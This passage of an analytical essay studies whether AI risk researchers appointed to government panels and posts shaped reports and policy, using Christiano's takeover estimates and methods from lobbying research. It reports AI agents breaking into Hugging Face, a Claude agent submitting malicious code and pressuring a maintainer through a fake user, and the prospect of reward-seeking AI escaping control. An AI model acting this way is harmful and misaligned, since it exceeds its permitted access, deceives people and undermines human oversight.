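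The difference in the share of signatories between the two routes could be due to chance. If five signatories had been distributed at random among the 33 government nominees and 32 senior advisers of 2025, four or more would have been advisers about one time in six. The evidence from employers is clearer. Eight of the 2026 edition's 33 writers worked for organisations outside government devoted mainly to the governance of advanced AI or to extreme risks, such as Apollo Research, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. None of the 33 government nominees of 2025 listed an employer of that kind.

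Bengio also invited Arvind Narayanan, who advised on both editions, and Sayash Kapoor, who helped write both. They are among the best-known critics of predictions of AI catastrophe. The procedures required a range of views, and a report written only by people worried about AI risk would have been easy to dismiss.

The British notice says that panel members "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries, which a nominee who works in a ministry is well placed to do. An AI risk researcher invited by the chair has more say over the text but lacks that access to a government. On this report, therefore, the people with the best access to governments were mostly not those who knew most about catastrophic risk.

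The UN panel mixes the two routes. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal published at Oxford, recommended keeping them separate, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The Assembly instead created one body of 40 individuals, who in March 2026 elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate known for her work on disinformation. Bengio's election is stronger evidence of influence than most seats are, because he had not picked the people who voted for him and few of them came from his part of the field. But he would probably have been a strong candidate whatever he thought about extinction, since he has a Turing Award and the UN calls him the world's most cited computer scientist.

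### How much the reports say about catastrophe

If members' concerns determined what a panel wrote, panels with more members worried about catastrophe should have written more about it. The table shows how much space the panels gave to biological and chemical weapons and to loss of control, used here as the topics closest to catastrophic risk.

| Document | Space given to catastrophic risk | Known signatories in the group behind it |
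|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | 19 of 96 pages on risks (20%) | 3% of nominees, 13% of senior advisers |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | 15 of 52 pages on risks (29%) | 17% of senior advisers |
| UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | 1 of 12 paragraphs in the executive summary (8%) | 3% of members |
| UN panel's brief on AI agents, September 2026 | The main subject | 3% of members |

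Adding cyberattacks, only some of which could be catastrophic, would raise the shares for the two editions of the International AI Safety Report to 27% and 42%.

The first three rows are consistent with membership having an effect, but the report's narrower scope is a simpler explanation. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had fewer pages on catastrophic risk than the first. The share rose because the report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. Removing the topics that were dropped or moved elsewhere would by itself have raised the share to about 38%. The actual share was lower because the other remaining topics grew relative to catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. Under the original procedures, the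 chair decided the scope. If that was still so, an AI risk researcher made the final decision on a change that gave catastrophic risk more prominence.

Bengio's two roles allow a better comparison. In the same year, he chaired a report in which catastrophic risk filled 29% of the pages on risk, and co-chaired another in which it filled one paragraph in 12 of the summary. His opinions were presumably the same in both roles. For the first report, he worked from the Bletchley Declaration, which stressed dangers from frontier AI, and had power over the final text. For the second, he shared the chair, needed the broad agreement of 40 people, and had to cover opportunities as well as risks, from farming to children's rights. The mandate and the rules for agreeing on a text probably affected the reports more than the chair's views did.

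The fourth row shows how much an event can change. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could choose the subjects of its briefs, and its first was about the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

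The membership was the same in September as in July, so a change of members cannot explain the new emphasis. A panel with only one known signatory devoted its first brief to the danger that AI risk researchers consider most important. Haas would expect this after a shock, when people who had not shared a specialist community's view begin to find it useful. Bengio's position as co-chair may have made this subject more likely, but the incident was widely reported and the panel would have looked odd ignoring it.

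### What became of the recommendations

The International AI Safety Report may not recommend policies, so it has no recommendations to trace. *Governing AI for Humanity* had seven.

One of the Advisory Body's recommendations was to create an international scientific panel on AI. Member states promised to do so in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly set up the panel 11 months later and appointed its members in February 2026. Minkara, writing for the UN's Washington information centre, calls the panel the "direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation.

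The Advisory Body published its final report only three days before states adopted the Compact, which they had been negotiating for months, so that report cannot be why the Compact includes the panel. An interim report in December 2023, or conversations during the negotiations, could have led to its inclusion. The idea was also already circulating, since the governments at Bletchley had commissioned their own scientific report within days of the Advisory Body's creation. The Advisory Body probably helped turn a popular idea into a UN institution, which has outlived the body itself. But only four of the Advisory Body's 39 members were known signatories, and the states that spoke in support of the panel in the Assembly wanted it for other reasons. The Group of 77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China stressed fair inclusion in AI governance, and China called capacity-building the "core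 issue" for the panel's future work.

The Advisory Body also recommended a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and skills. The Compact asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing instead of creating the fund.

Neither proposal was mainly about catastrophe. The idea closest to AI risk researchers' concerns was an international institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. *Governing AI for Humanity* said states might need to consider one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, but did not recommend creating one. The bodies the UN later created, the panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, have no regulatory or enforcement powers.

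### Official standing, dilution and delay

Supporters of such panels can point to the EU Code's chairs and Kyle's department, which both used the International AI Safety Report. An official who would hesitate to quote a campaign group on loss of control can safely quote a panel that 30 governments helped guide. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) said that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its members included people from the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

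At the launch, Guterres told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Le Poidevin wrote for Reuters that a UN panel had warned there were "no guarantees" the technology would not cause catastrophic harm. This was blunter than the report's summary, where the lack of guarantees concerned whether AI agents would follow instructions. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations. Few people who read about the UN panel's warning would have known this, and the claim still gained some authority from the UN.

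There is also good evidence of dilution. The UN panel's members affirm only "broad" agreement with the findings and don't have to endorse every point. The summary lists fraud, disinformation and financial manipulation alongside biotechnology and cyberattacks as things that might lead to catastrophic outcomes, so a reader could conclude that the panel was warning about a severe increase in scams. The mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so the panel cannot assess the risks of putting AI in charge of weapons.

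Some critics think consensus has also weakened the report in another way. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that its definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the systems. The definition builds on earlier ones from the OECD and the EU but further separates designers from their products. Salvaggio thinks this apparent attempt at neutrality has political effects, because policies based on the report may overlook who is responsible. The criticism also applies to warnings of catastrophe, since a sentence about AI systems violating their instructions can describe a real danger but leave out the company that trained them.

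It is harder to support the charge that governments set up panels to postpone decisions. The UN did move slowly. Guterres convened the Advisory Body in October 2023, and the scientific panel it proposed published its first report 33 months later. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Haas had noted that leaders can use expert findings to justify waiting, and a minister could do so here by quoting only the first half of the dilemma.

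But governments that wanted rules did not wait for a panel. During those 33 months, the EU finished negotiating the AI Act, brought it into force and began applying its requirements for general-purpose models. The Trump administration had more reason than most to welcome an excuse for inaction, but it voted against the UN panel rather than use it as one. Speed also depends on the type of document. The panel released its brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months after the break-in, early enough for leaders meeting in New York that week to read it, but had to release it unedited.

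At the appointment vote in February, Britain asked the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. That would help outsiders judge the panel's influence, particularly if it also published successive drafts, as the European Commission did with the Code. They could then see whether a warning about loss of control had grown weaker between the experts' first draft and the final version. The panel's next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

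## What appointees said before, during and after office

People may also weaken their warnings when they take a government post. The public would then lose a critic when the government gained an adviser, roughly as theorists of co-optation would expect. But an appointee who is quiet in public could also be giving ministers the same warnings in private. Public statements can help to distinguish these possibilities if the person spoke freely both before and after holding the post.

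### Four reasons for a milder tone

An appointee whose tone becomes milder in office may have changed their mind. Someone who spends a year testing unreleased models might find them less dangerous than expected. In that case, the milder tone should last after the job ends, at least until new evidence appears.

If an appointee's tone changed in office only because of rules on official speech, their beliefs stayed the same, and the old tone should return soon after the rules stop applying, even in a month without any AI news. It should also return if the appointee had little time to write while in office, or was avoiding embarrassing a minister they hoped to persuade.

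Governments may also choose people who were already moderate. Such appointees sound milder than the most outspoken people in their field, but what they say should stay the same before, during and after office.

An appointee's change of tone after leaving office may instead reflect a general shift in opinion. If so, researchers who never took a post should change their tone at the same time, and the date of departure should make no difference. Much of the shift in 2025 and 2026 was towards alarm. The House of Lords Library quotes an October 2025 speech in which the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised the risk of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", though he said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government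 to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" development. An appointee who repeated a 2023 warning word for word would by then have sounded fairly ordinary.

### What officials may say in public

British civil servants must carry out the policy of the government in office, whatever they think of it. The Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, and that duty continues after they leave. They need permission to publish or broadcast anything that draws on their official experience. Senior officials also may not speak publicly on matters of national political controversy, which include whether Parliament should pass an AI law but usually not whether a safety test is reliable. The rules therefore restrict policy demands more than technical warnings.

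Some people who do government work in Britain are not civil servants, including staff of ARIA, the research funding agency, and outside chairs such as Ian Hogarth. The chairs' terms of appointment usually require discretion. Former officials can give their views on AI policy if they don't disclose confidential information, though the most senior may face limits on lobbying for up to two years.

American federal employees have more formal freedom to speak. The First Amendment gives them some protection when they speak as private citizens on public questions, although courts weigh this against disruption to the agency. The Supreme Court held in 2006 that this protection does not cover statements they make as part of their job. Ethics rules forbid them to use non-public information or to imply that their agency shares their opinions. The Hatch Act restricts their partisan political activity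 but does not restrict them from expressing views about AI.

Many outside advisers to the US government are "special government employees", whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. Like regular employees, they may not use non-public information, but the Hatch Act applies to them only while they are on duty. People who leave federal service must still protect classified information, and they face limits on lobbying about matters they handled. These rules don't stop current or former advisers from publishing personal forecasts of AI risk.

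### Christiano's record

Paul Christiano was on the moderate side of his field before he joined the US centre, so someone looking for a moderate among AI risk researchers might well have chosen him. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists his estimate of the risk as 10–20%, compared with about 30% for the average person working on AI alignment and over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. His figure was still higher than the 5–10% that the median machine learning researcher gave in a survey. In an October 2023 essay, he supported companies' voluntary safety policies as a step towards regulation. He also thought an enforced global pause would reduce the risk further if the world could agree on one.

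After Paul Christiano joined the government in April 2024, he published few if any estimates of AI risk for about two years. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* described his work in terms of national security and reducing risks. His short MATS profile, from his time as an adviser, lists his jobs and doctorate but not his view of the danger.

He began writing openly again before he left the government. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he announced that he had returned to run the Alignment Research Center and was working one day a week at the US centre as a special government employee. In the same post, he warned that AI systems trained to seek reward might eventually escape human control in order to cheat without being penalised.

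His warnings therefore resumed while he was part-time, before he left, which is evidence against a lasting change of belief. American rules would probably have let him publish a personal forecast all along, so he more likely stayed quiet because he lacked time and wanted to be tactful than because the law stopped him. Staff reportedly opposed his appointment, which gave him a particular reason for tact. But the Hugging Face incident may also have made him more worried, and the timing doesn't show whether he resumed his warnings because of that or because he had more freedom.

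Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, and two texts about the appointment show how much setting can affect tone. In the Foundation's announcement, he called alignment "a difficult technical problem". In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on his own site, Christiano (2026) warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He presumably believed both statements, but someone who had read only the announcement would have thought him much less worried.

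### Why Christiano's figures cannot be subtracted

In April 2023 Christiano published a set of probabilities, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* turns into charts. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as AI-assisted war, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. He warned readers that his numbers changed from day to day and that they should treat them as having half a significant figure. That month he told the Bankless podcast that there was "maybe" a 10–20% chance of a takeover in which most humans die, as Fortune (2023) reported.

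His later figures concern other events and other periods.

| Date | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | No deadline | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most humans die, from any cause | Ten years after powerful AI | 20% |
| 2026, after the Hugging Face incident | AI takeover | No deadline | Similar to 20–30% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
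| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover if development goes as fast as possible | Three years | About 50% |
| November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | Maybe 20% |

The "nearer 10% than 1%" figure comes from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which Christiano spoke as a private citizen. The last two rows come from his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, which Wells (2026) reported on in *Driverless* and Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*.

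Christiano's figures of 22% in April 2023 and 10% in November 2026 do not show that he became less worried, because the 22% had no deadline and the 10% covered a single year. If a 10% risk recurred every year, the total after three years would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Christiano has not said that the risk would stay constant, so this conversion is only an illustration.

The two takeover estimates without a deadline are easier to compare. They were 22% in 2023 and something like 20–30% in 2026, which is hardly a change given how rough his estimates are. His estimates for a world that takes no care are also similar. In 2023 he thought a takeover was about 50% likely if nobody tried to prevent it, and in November 2026 he called it something like a coin flip if developers went as fast as possible, though that later estimate covered only three years. He seems to have changed his mind more about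 how soon a takeover might happen than about how likely it was eventually.

AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime. In April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old. By November 2026 AI agents had broken into outside companies, and Christiano was citing hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He now saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. Someone who had never worked for a government could have revised their forecast just as sharply in response to these advances.

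His figures from September and November 2026 both include the coming year, but they don't show whether he became much more worried or hardly changed his view. In September he put the risk at 4%, and ten weeks later he called it "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The second statement is about orders of magnitude, and in that sense 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1%, since it is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. There is no public sign that he left the advisory post between the two statements, so release from official duties is a poor explanation for any increase.

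Second-hand reports also conflict about the period the coin flip covered. Wilkins attached it to "the next year or so", while Wells, who quoted the lectures at length, said it applied to three years of development at full speed.

### Hogarth, Irving and Dalrymple

Hogarth's demands changed more than Christiano's numbers did. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (April 2023), he asked governments to question AI leaders under oath about their timelines and to obtain from them a complete record of the security problems they had found in their models. He supported significant regulation and a plan to turn the leading companies into an organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He also wrote that he could no longer invest in companies that contributed to the race, although he still held a small stake in Anthropic.

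By September, Hogarth was running the government's taskforce without pay. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) reported that the taskforce would prioritize nearer-term risks, such as AI tools for cyberattacks and pathogen design, and contrasted this with his essay. When asked what access the companies had given the government to their models, Hogarth declined to share details, although five months earlier he had wanted the companies to answer such questions under oath.

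His official reports were about building an organisation. The second, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, covered recruitment, computing power and partnerships with outside groups, including work on deceptive behaviour by AI. That work is close to the concern of his essay, so he had not dropped the subject. The third, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), announced two research directors and a research staff of 23, which he wanted to more than double by the end of the year. Neither report's summary includes a call for a CERN-like body or hearings under oath, though a progress report would be an unusual place for such proposals.

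He may have changed his mind, but that is unlikely to explain such a quick shift. His new job was to run a research team for a government that wanted the companies' cooperation, and publicly demanding that those companies be restructured would have made that cooperation harder to get. If he now returns to the essay's proposals, that would be good evidence that his office, rather than a change of opinion, caused the shift.

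Geoffrey Irving's message changed less. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he recalled writing when he joined that risky actions are easier to avoid if there are plenty of safe, beneficial alternatives, and that the institute could help create them. While he was chief scientist, he explained why current safety techniques may struggle to achieve high reliability, according to the description of a March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. When he announced his departure, he wrote that technical safety research was moving too slowly and that coordination among developers and society lacked resources. He did not call for a pause or a new law alongside these warnings. He plans to keep an advisory role, so it is not yet known what he would say with no official ties.

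While serving as a programme director at ARIA, David Dalrymple warned in a January 2026 newspaper interview that economic pressure could lead companies to deploy powerful AI before safety science had caught up. But DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026) reported this as a warning from ARIA. Governments restrict what officials say partly because the public often mistakes one employee's opinion for the organisation's position.

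| Date | Person and role | Claim | Policy demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Hogarth, investor | AI could make humanity obsolete or destroy it | Hearings under oath, regulation, a CERN-like body |
| September 2023 | Hogarth, taskforce chair | AI tools will increase the threat of cyberattacks | No new demand on companies; more government research |
| April 2023 | Christiano, head of a nonprofit | 22% chance of takeover, no deadline | None attached to the figure |
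| September 2026 | Christiano, part-time adviser and OpenAI Foundation board member | 4% risk in one year, 15% in three | Domestic and international coordination |
| November 2026 | Christiano, same roles as far as is known | Takeover risk nearer 10% than 1% in a year | Stop improving training algorithms until security is better |
| January 2026 | Dalrymple, ARIA programme director | Deployment may outrun safety science | None reported |
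| March 2026 | Irving, chief scientist, UK institute | Safety techniques may not be reliable enough | None reported |

British officials in these cases could warn of danger in public but did not demand particular laws. Britain's speech rules would explain this, although Dalrymple was outside the civil service and still made no reported demand. The institute's November letter to Andy Burnham followed the same pattern. A study that measured only how alarmed people sounded would miss the restriction on what they could ask for.

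### Worried researchers who stayed outside government

Yudkowsky is a poor match for Christiano, though he is the obvious contrast with these appointees. In 2023 he put the risk above 90% and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He already sounded more extreme than Christiano before Christiano took a government job, so the same difference in 2025 would not be evidence that the job changed Christiano's views. Yudkowsky's demands also could not rise much further as AI advanced, so they are not a good measure of how opinion shifted.

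Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, is closer to Christiano on at least one argument. In an interview with Rodriguez, he described security experts at AI companies who assumed that China's government had probably already penetrated their systems, and who said that effective protection would slow their companies down in the race. Christiano's case for a pause rests on a similar fear that if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Christiano could have seen this problem without a government post, though his work on national security may have made him take it more seriously.

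Christiano's call to slow down was part of a wider shift, and the company employees who signed the July 2026 letter are a better guide to it. Most were presumably not former officials, and they asked for slower development four months before Christiano did so in Toronto. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) also mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, warning that the race to build powerful models threatened humanity's existence.

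But he asked for more than the deliberate pacing of development that the letter mentioned. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he wanted an immediate slowdown, including "not training GPT-7", until developers had the means to slow down safely later. He told Patel that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they fixed their weak security, which might take six to 12 months. He admitted that few people shared this view. The general shift therefore probably explains why he spoke with more urgency, but not everything he asked for.

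Company employees are a flawed comparison group because they can't speak freely either. They also have employers to please, and some have shares to protect. Academics with permanent jobs would be a better comparison, if enough of them held similar views in 2023.

The record on James Phillips is limited in a different way, because it has nothing comparable from his time in office. After leaving his post as the prime minister's special adviser on science and technology, he discussed the threat from superintelligence at length in Phillips and Yudkowsky (2023), *‘We need to be terrified for our lives’*. He may have been voicing concerns he already had in office, or he may have become alarmed later, as many people did after GPT-4 came out four months before the discussion.

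### Public silence and private advice

Appointees who stop speaking publicly may leave the public worse informed. Staff who test unreleased models know things that outside critics do not, and they go quiet just when their knowledge becomes most useful. The debate then depends more on company executives, who have products to sell, and on campaigners who have not seen the evidence. A minister can also cite a famous critic's appointment as reassurance while the critic is in no position to contradict it, and the decision at issue may be years old by the time the critic is free to speak.

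Defenders of private advice reply that one conversation with a minister can achieve more than a hundred articles. Hogarth stopped campaigning when he took control of a £100 million programme. The announcement of his job, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, promised the chair delegated authority to make decisions quickly. Irving wrote that people at the institute had plenty of access to very senior decision-makers who wanted to understand AI. An adviser who criticised ministers in the newspapers would soon lose that access.

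The reply depends on ministers taking the advice, which outsiders usually cannot check. In Britain, private access had still not produced the promised AI bill. Hogarth's case is stronger, since he helped create an organisation whose evidence other people can use in public debate without its staff taking part. To show his Toronto audience an AI deceiving people, Christiano used a test by the UK institute, as described in *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026). A Claude agent had submitted malicious code to a software project and then used a fake user to pressure its maintainer.

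How much the public loses when an appointee goes quiet also depends on who else is speaking. In spring 2023, few people with inside knowledge of AI companies were calling for strict controls, so it mattered more when Hogarth stopped doing so. By late 2026 hundreds were, so the public lost less when one more adviser went quiet, unless that adviser had seen something in government that nobody else could report.

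Critics can call appointees co-opted for staying quiet, but they can also call them hypocritical for speaking out. Wilkins argued that Christiano's warnings made little sense from someone who sat on the board of OpenAI, and asked why people who believed such things would not spend every waking hour trying to stop the technology. Headlines about the lectures introduced Christiano as an OpenAI board member rather than as a government adviser, so his official experience, though it may have improved his arguments, was not what made them news.

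### A study large enough to answer the question

Only Christiano has a detailed record from both before his government job and after his duties shrank, and he had apparently not left completely. Jade Leung's views on legislation while she was advising the prime minister are not public, and Collin Burns left too soon to have a record in office. Researchers who choose cases with plenty of quotations will also miss the appointees who said least, who may have been the most affected by speech rules.

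A proper study would start with a complete list of appointees and match each with someone who had held similar views but never taken a post. Researchers would collect everything both people published from, say, two years before the appointment to two years after it ended, and note any long silences. They would record the event, period and any conditions for each forecast, and code policy demands separately from estimates of danger. They would also record whether the appointee was full-time, part-time or unpaid. Two people should code each statement without knowing the speaker's job, although they could infer the date from a mention of GPT-7.

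Comparing both groups month by month would remove much of the effect of AI news, which reaches everyone at once. The date an appointee went part-time would matter as much as the date they left. Interviews with former appointees could help separate the effect of legal limits on what they said from the effects of tact and lack of time, though they may prefer to blame the rules.

The main obstacle is the small number of appointees. Suppose coders rate severity on a five-point scale and individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A conventional study would need about 35 appointees and 35 matched outsiders for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one point. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 140 people in each group. Only about ten people among the British and American leaders, the UK institute's named hires and the drafters of the EU's Code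 meet the strict definition of an AI risk researcher. A study could add junior staff and researchers from other countries, but many of them have published too little to show whether a job changed what they were willing to say.

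## Statistical studies of connections, expertise and turnover in other fields

Researchers in other fields have had far more people to study. American lobbyists must register and report their fees, central banks name the people who set interest rates, and the US government keeps career records on millions of employees. The methods that economists and political scientists developed to study these groups can help separate access from expertise, although none of the people in them worked on AI policy as appointees.

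### What a lobbyist loses when a senator leaves

Many American lobbyists used to work for members of Congress. These lobbyists tend to say that clients pay for their knowledge of policy and procedure, while critics say that clients pay for their connections. A senator's former aide has both, so we can't tell from income alone which one clients are paying for.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separated connections from expertise by measuring how the revenue of lobbyists who had been Senate aides changed when their former senator left office. The former aides still knew as much about health policy or the tax code, but had lost their contact in the Senate. Their revenue fell by 24% on average. The fall was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior. Conversable Economist's *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (2012) quotes the article's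 estimate of the loss, about $182,000 a year for each affected lobbyist, and its finding that former aides became less likely to work as lobbyists at all.

One objection is that weak aides might have worked for weak senators whose careers were already in decline. In *The Power of K Street*, the same economists reply that revenue would then have fallen gradually. Instead, it dropped sharply in the six months after the senator left and recovered only a little over the next two and a half years.

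The share of a lobbyist's value that comes from connections could be higher or lower than 24%. It could be higher because these lobbyists lost one connection and presumably kept others. It could be lower because a former aide also knows how one particular senator thinks, and that knowledge loses its value on the same day as the connection, so some of the 24% is very narrow expertise.

To use this method on AI appointees, researchers would look for advisers who stayed in post after a patron left. Suppose ministers accepted 12 of an adviser's 20 recommendations in the year before the patron left and 7 of 20 in the year after, while the figure for similar advisers whose patrons stayed went from 11 to 10. The loss of the patron then explains a fall of 20 percentage points. That would suggest the adviser had temporary access, whereas no such fall would suggest the adviser supplied expertise or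 had lasting influence. The researchers would need a dated log of recommendations, including rejected ones, which governments do not publish.

The method would work less well for AI appointees than for lobbyists. Clients pay lobbyists to persuade, so fees reflect how persuasive clients think the lobbyists are, but an appointee's salary stays the same whether or not ministers listen. Also, the Senate changes little when one of its 100 members leaves, while a new president or prime minister brings new aims. When Gina Raimondo left the Commerce Department, Paul Christiano lost a patron and a sympathetic administration at the same time.

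A cabinet reshuffle is a cleaner test. In September 2025, Peter Kyle moved from the science department to the business department while Keir Starmer remained prime minister. Jade Leung had reported to both men, so she lost only the less powerful of her two patrons. If her advice from before and after the move ever becomes public, it will be worth comparing.

Interviews are a poor substitute for such records. *The Power of K Street* cites a 1989 survey in which lobbyists rated knowledge of policy and process above personal connections. Former AI appointees would probably do the same, since few people like to think that a minister listened to them only because the minister liked them.

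### Do lobbyists follow politicians or subjects?

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, used federal records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated lobbyists as connected to the politicians whose campaigns they had donated to. They called a lobbyist a specialist if the same issue made up at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, by value, each year.

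Their main test used members of Congress who changed committees. Lobbyists tended to follow the members they were connected to into new subjects, although a lobbyist who sells knowledge of health care has no reason to take up defence because a friend in Congress has moved to a defence committee. The overlap between the member's new subjects and the lobbyist's new subjects was 17% to 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on what else the economists held constant. Specialists followed less than other lobbyists, and there was no sign that lobbyists followed politicians from a different party.

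Another test did find a role for expertise. In economic models of advice, a politician learns more from two advisers with opposite biases than from one, because each makes it harder for the other to exaggerate. A politician who wants information should therefore be more willing to deal with opponents if they are experts. Among the non-specialists connected to a typical politician, 17% belonged to the other party, and the share was about nine percentage points higher among specialists. This gap would have no obvious explanation if lobbying were only an exchange of favours.

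Bertrand and colleagues then compared what clients paid for each asset.

| Comparison | Connections | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a lobbying assignment | 8–10% higher with a relevant connection on the team | 3–5% higher with a relevant specialist on the team |
| Individual lobbyist's effect on price | 6–10% higher for those with many connections | No premium, and possibly a discount |
| When conditions become favourable | Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones while their party held power | Specialists earned no more when spending on their subject rose |

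Both measures are rough. Donations identified only about 40% of the pairs in which the lobbyist had once worked for the politician, and a narrow range of work doesn't prove deep knowledge.

The prices also reflect what was scarce, which may not be what mattered most to the politicians. When an issue attracted more lobbying, non-specialists moved into it, so clients had little reason to pay specialists more. But in 2023 few people outside the AI companies had worked on frontier models, and a government could not have staffed a testing team with generalists. A well-paid scientist at the UK institute could earn more than a new director, as one would expect if expertise was the scarce asset. The higher price of connections in lobbying is therefore a poor guide to AI appointments.

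The committee test has a simple equivalent for AI advisers. Suppose ten ministers who each hired an AI adviser move to other departments, and three of the advisers follow them. If only one in ten of the ministers' other specialists follows, the difference of two in ten measures attachment to the minister rather than to the subject. The test would need only job histories and reshuffle dates, many of which are public.

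If an adviser followed a minister from AI to transport, that would be good evidence of access through a patron. But staying with AI would be weak evidence against it, because a machine learning researcher's years of training are a reason to stay anyway. Henry de Zoete's return to AI under Labour is a little more informative, because he had no research career in the field.

Researchers could also adapt the opposite-party test by asking whether a government that plays down catastrophic risk still hires people who warn about it, particularly for technical jobs. The Trump administration kept Christiano on and initially chose Collin Burns, which suggests that it wanted their expertise. But if worried people are more common among qualified testers than among general policy advisers, the same pattern would appear in a government that never considered their views. Researchers would therefore need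 to know the share of worried people in each pool of candidates, which nobody has measured.

Neither lobbying study shows how far lobbyists changed policy, since clients may pay well for meetings that have no effect on it. A later review of the field, Bombardini and Trebbi's *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, lists lobbying's effect on governments' choice of policies as one of the main unresolved problems of method.

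### Central bankers' careers and their decisions

Central bankers can change policy directly because they set interest rates. In *Paper Autonomy, Private Ambition*, a 2003 conference paper, the political scientist Christopher Adolph compared central bankers' earlier careers with inflation in 20 rich democracies over half a century. His 2013 book, *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics*, added developing countries.

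Adolph's essay *The Missing Politics of Central Banks* summarises the results. Boards with many former private financiers delivered lower inflation and, in countries with weak labour movements such as the United States and Britain, higher unemployment. Boards with many former officials from other public agencies tended to do the opposite. The essay gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

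Adolph offers two explanations. The first is that people absorb the values of their profession, and private bankers learn to care a great deal about inflation. The second is that central bankers want good jobs after they leave office, so they have a reason to please whoever can provide them. Adolph calls these outsiders "shadow principals". In AI, they could include the companies that hire former officials and the foundations that pay for research on catastrophic risk.

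These explanations imply different behaviour by AI appointees. If early careers shape people's values, someone who spent years on catastrophic risk should make stricter decisions than a colleague from industry, wherever each works next. If future jobs matter more, officials who later join AI companies should have been more lenient towards them while in office. Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic is little evidence of this without a record of Kelly's individual decisions about the company and its rivals.

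The selection problem affects this research too, since a government that wants low inflation may appoint financiers who already agree with it.

Votes would help, because every member of a board faces the same case. On a hypothetical board of nine that votes on whether AI models need stronger safeguards before release, members who came from AI risk research might vote for them 70% of the time and the others 45%. Differences between the models couldn't explain that gap. But one appointee would change few outcomes. If the other eight members vote independently, each with a 45% chance of supporting safeguards, they will split four to four about 26% of the time, and only then would the ninth vote decide the result. Replacing an ordinary member with an AI risk researcher would therefore raise the chance of stronger safeguards by about seven percentage points (0.25 × 0.26). Estimating this for a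 real board would require its members' votes and career histories.

The British and American testing bodies have no such votes to study, and they cannot block a release. The closest equivalent would be the EU scientific panel's votes on formal alerts, if it published how its members voted.

Adolph also argues that the backgrounds of a central bank's members matter more when the bank is legally independent, because the members are freer to act on their own preferences. Kyle's 2024 proposal to put the UK institute at arm's length from ministers could similarly have made the choice of director matter more, though its supporters might have seen independence as a way to keep politics out of testing.

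### Who leaves after an election

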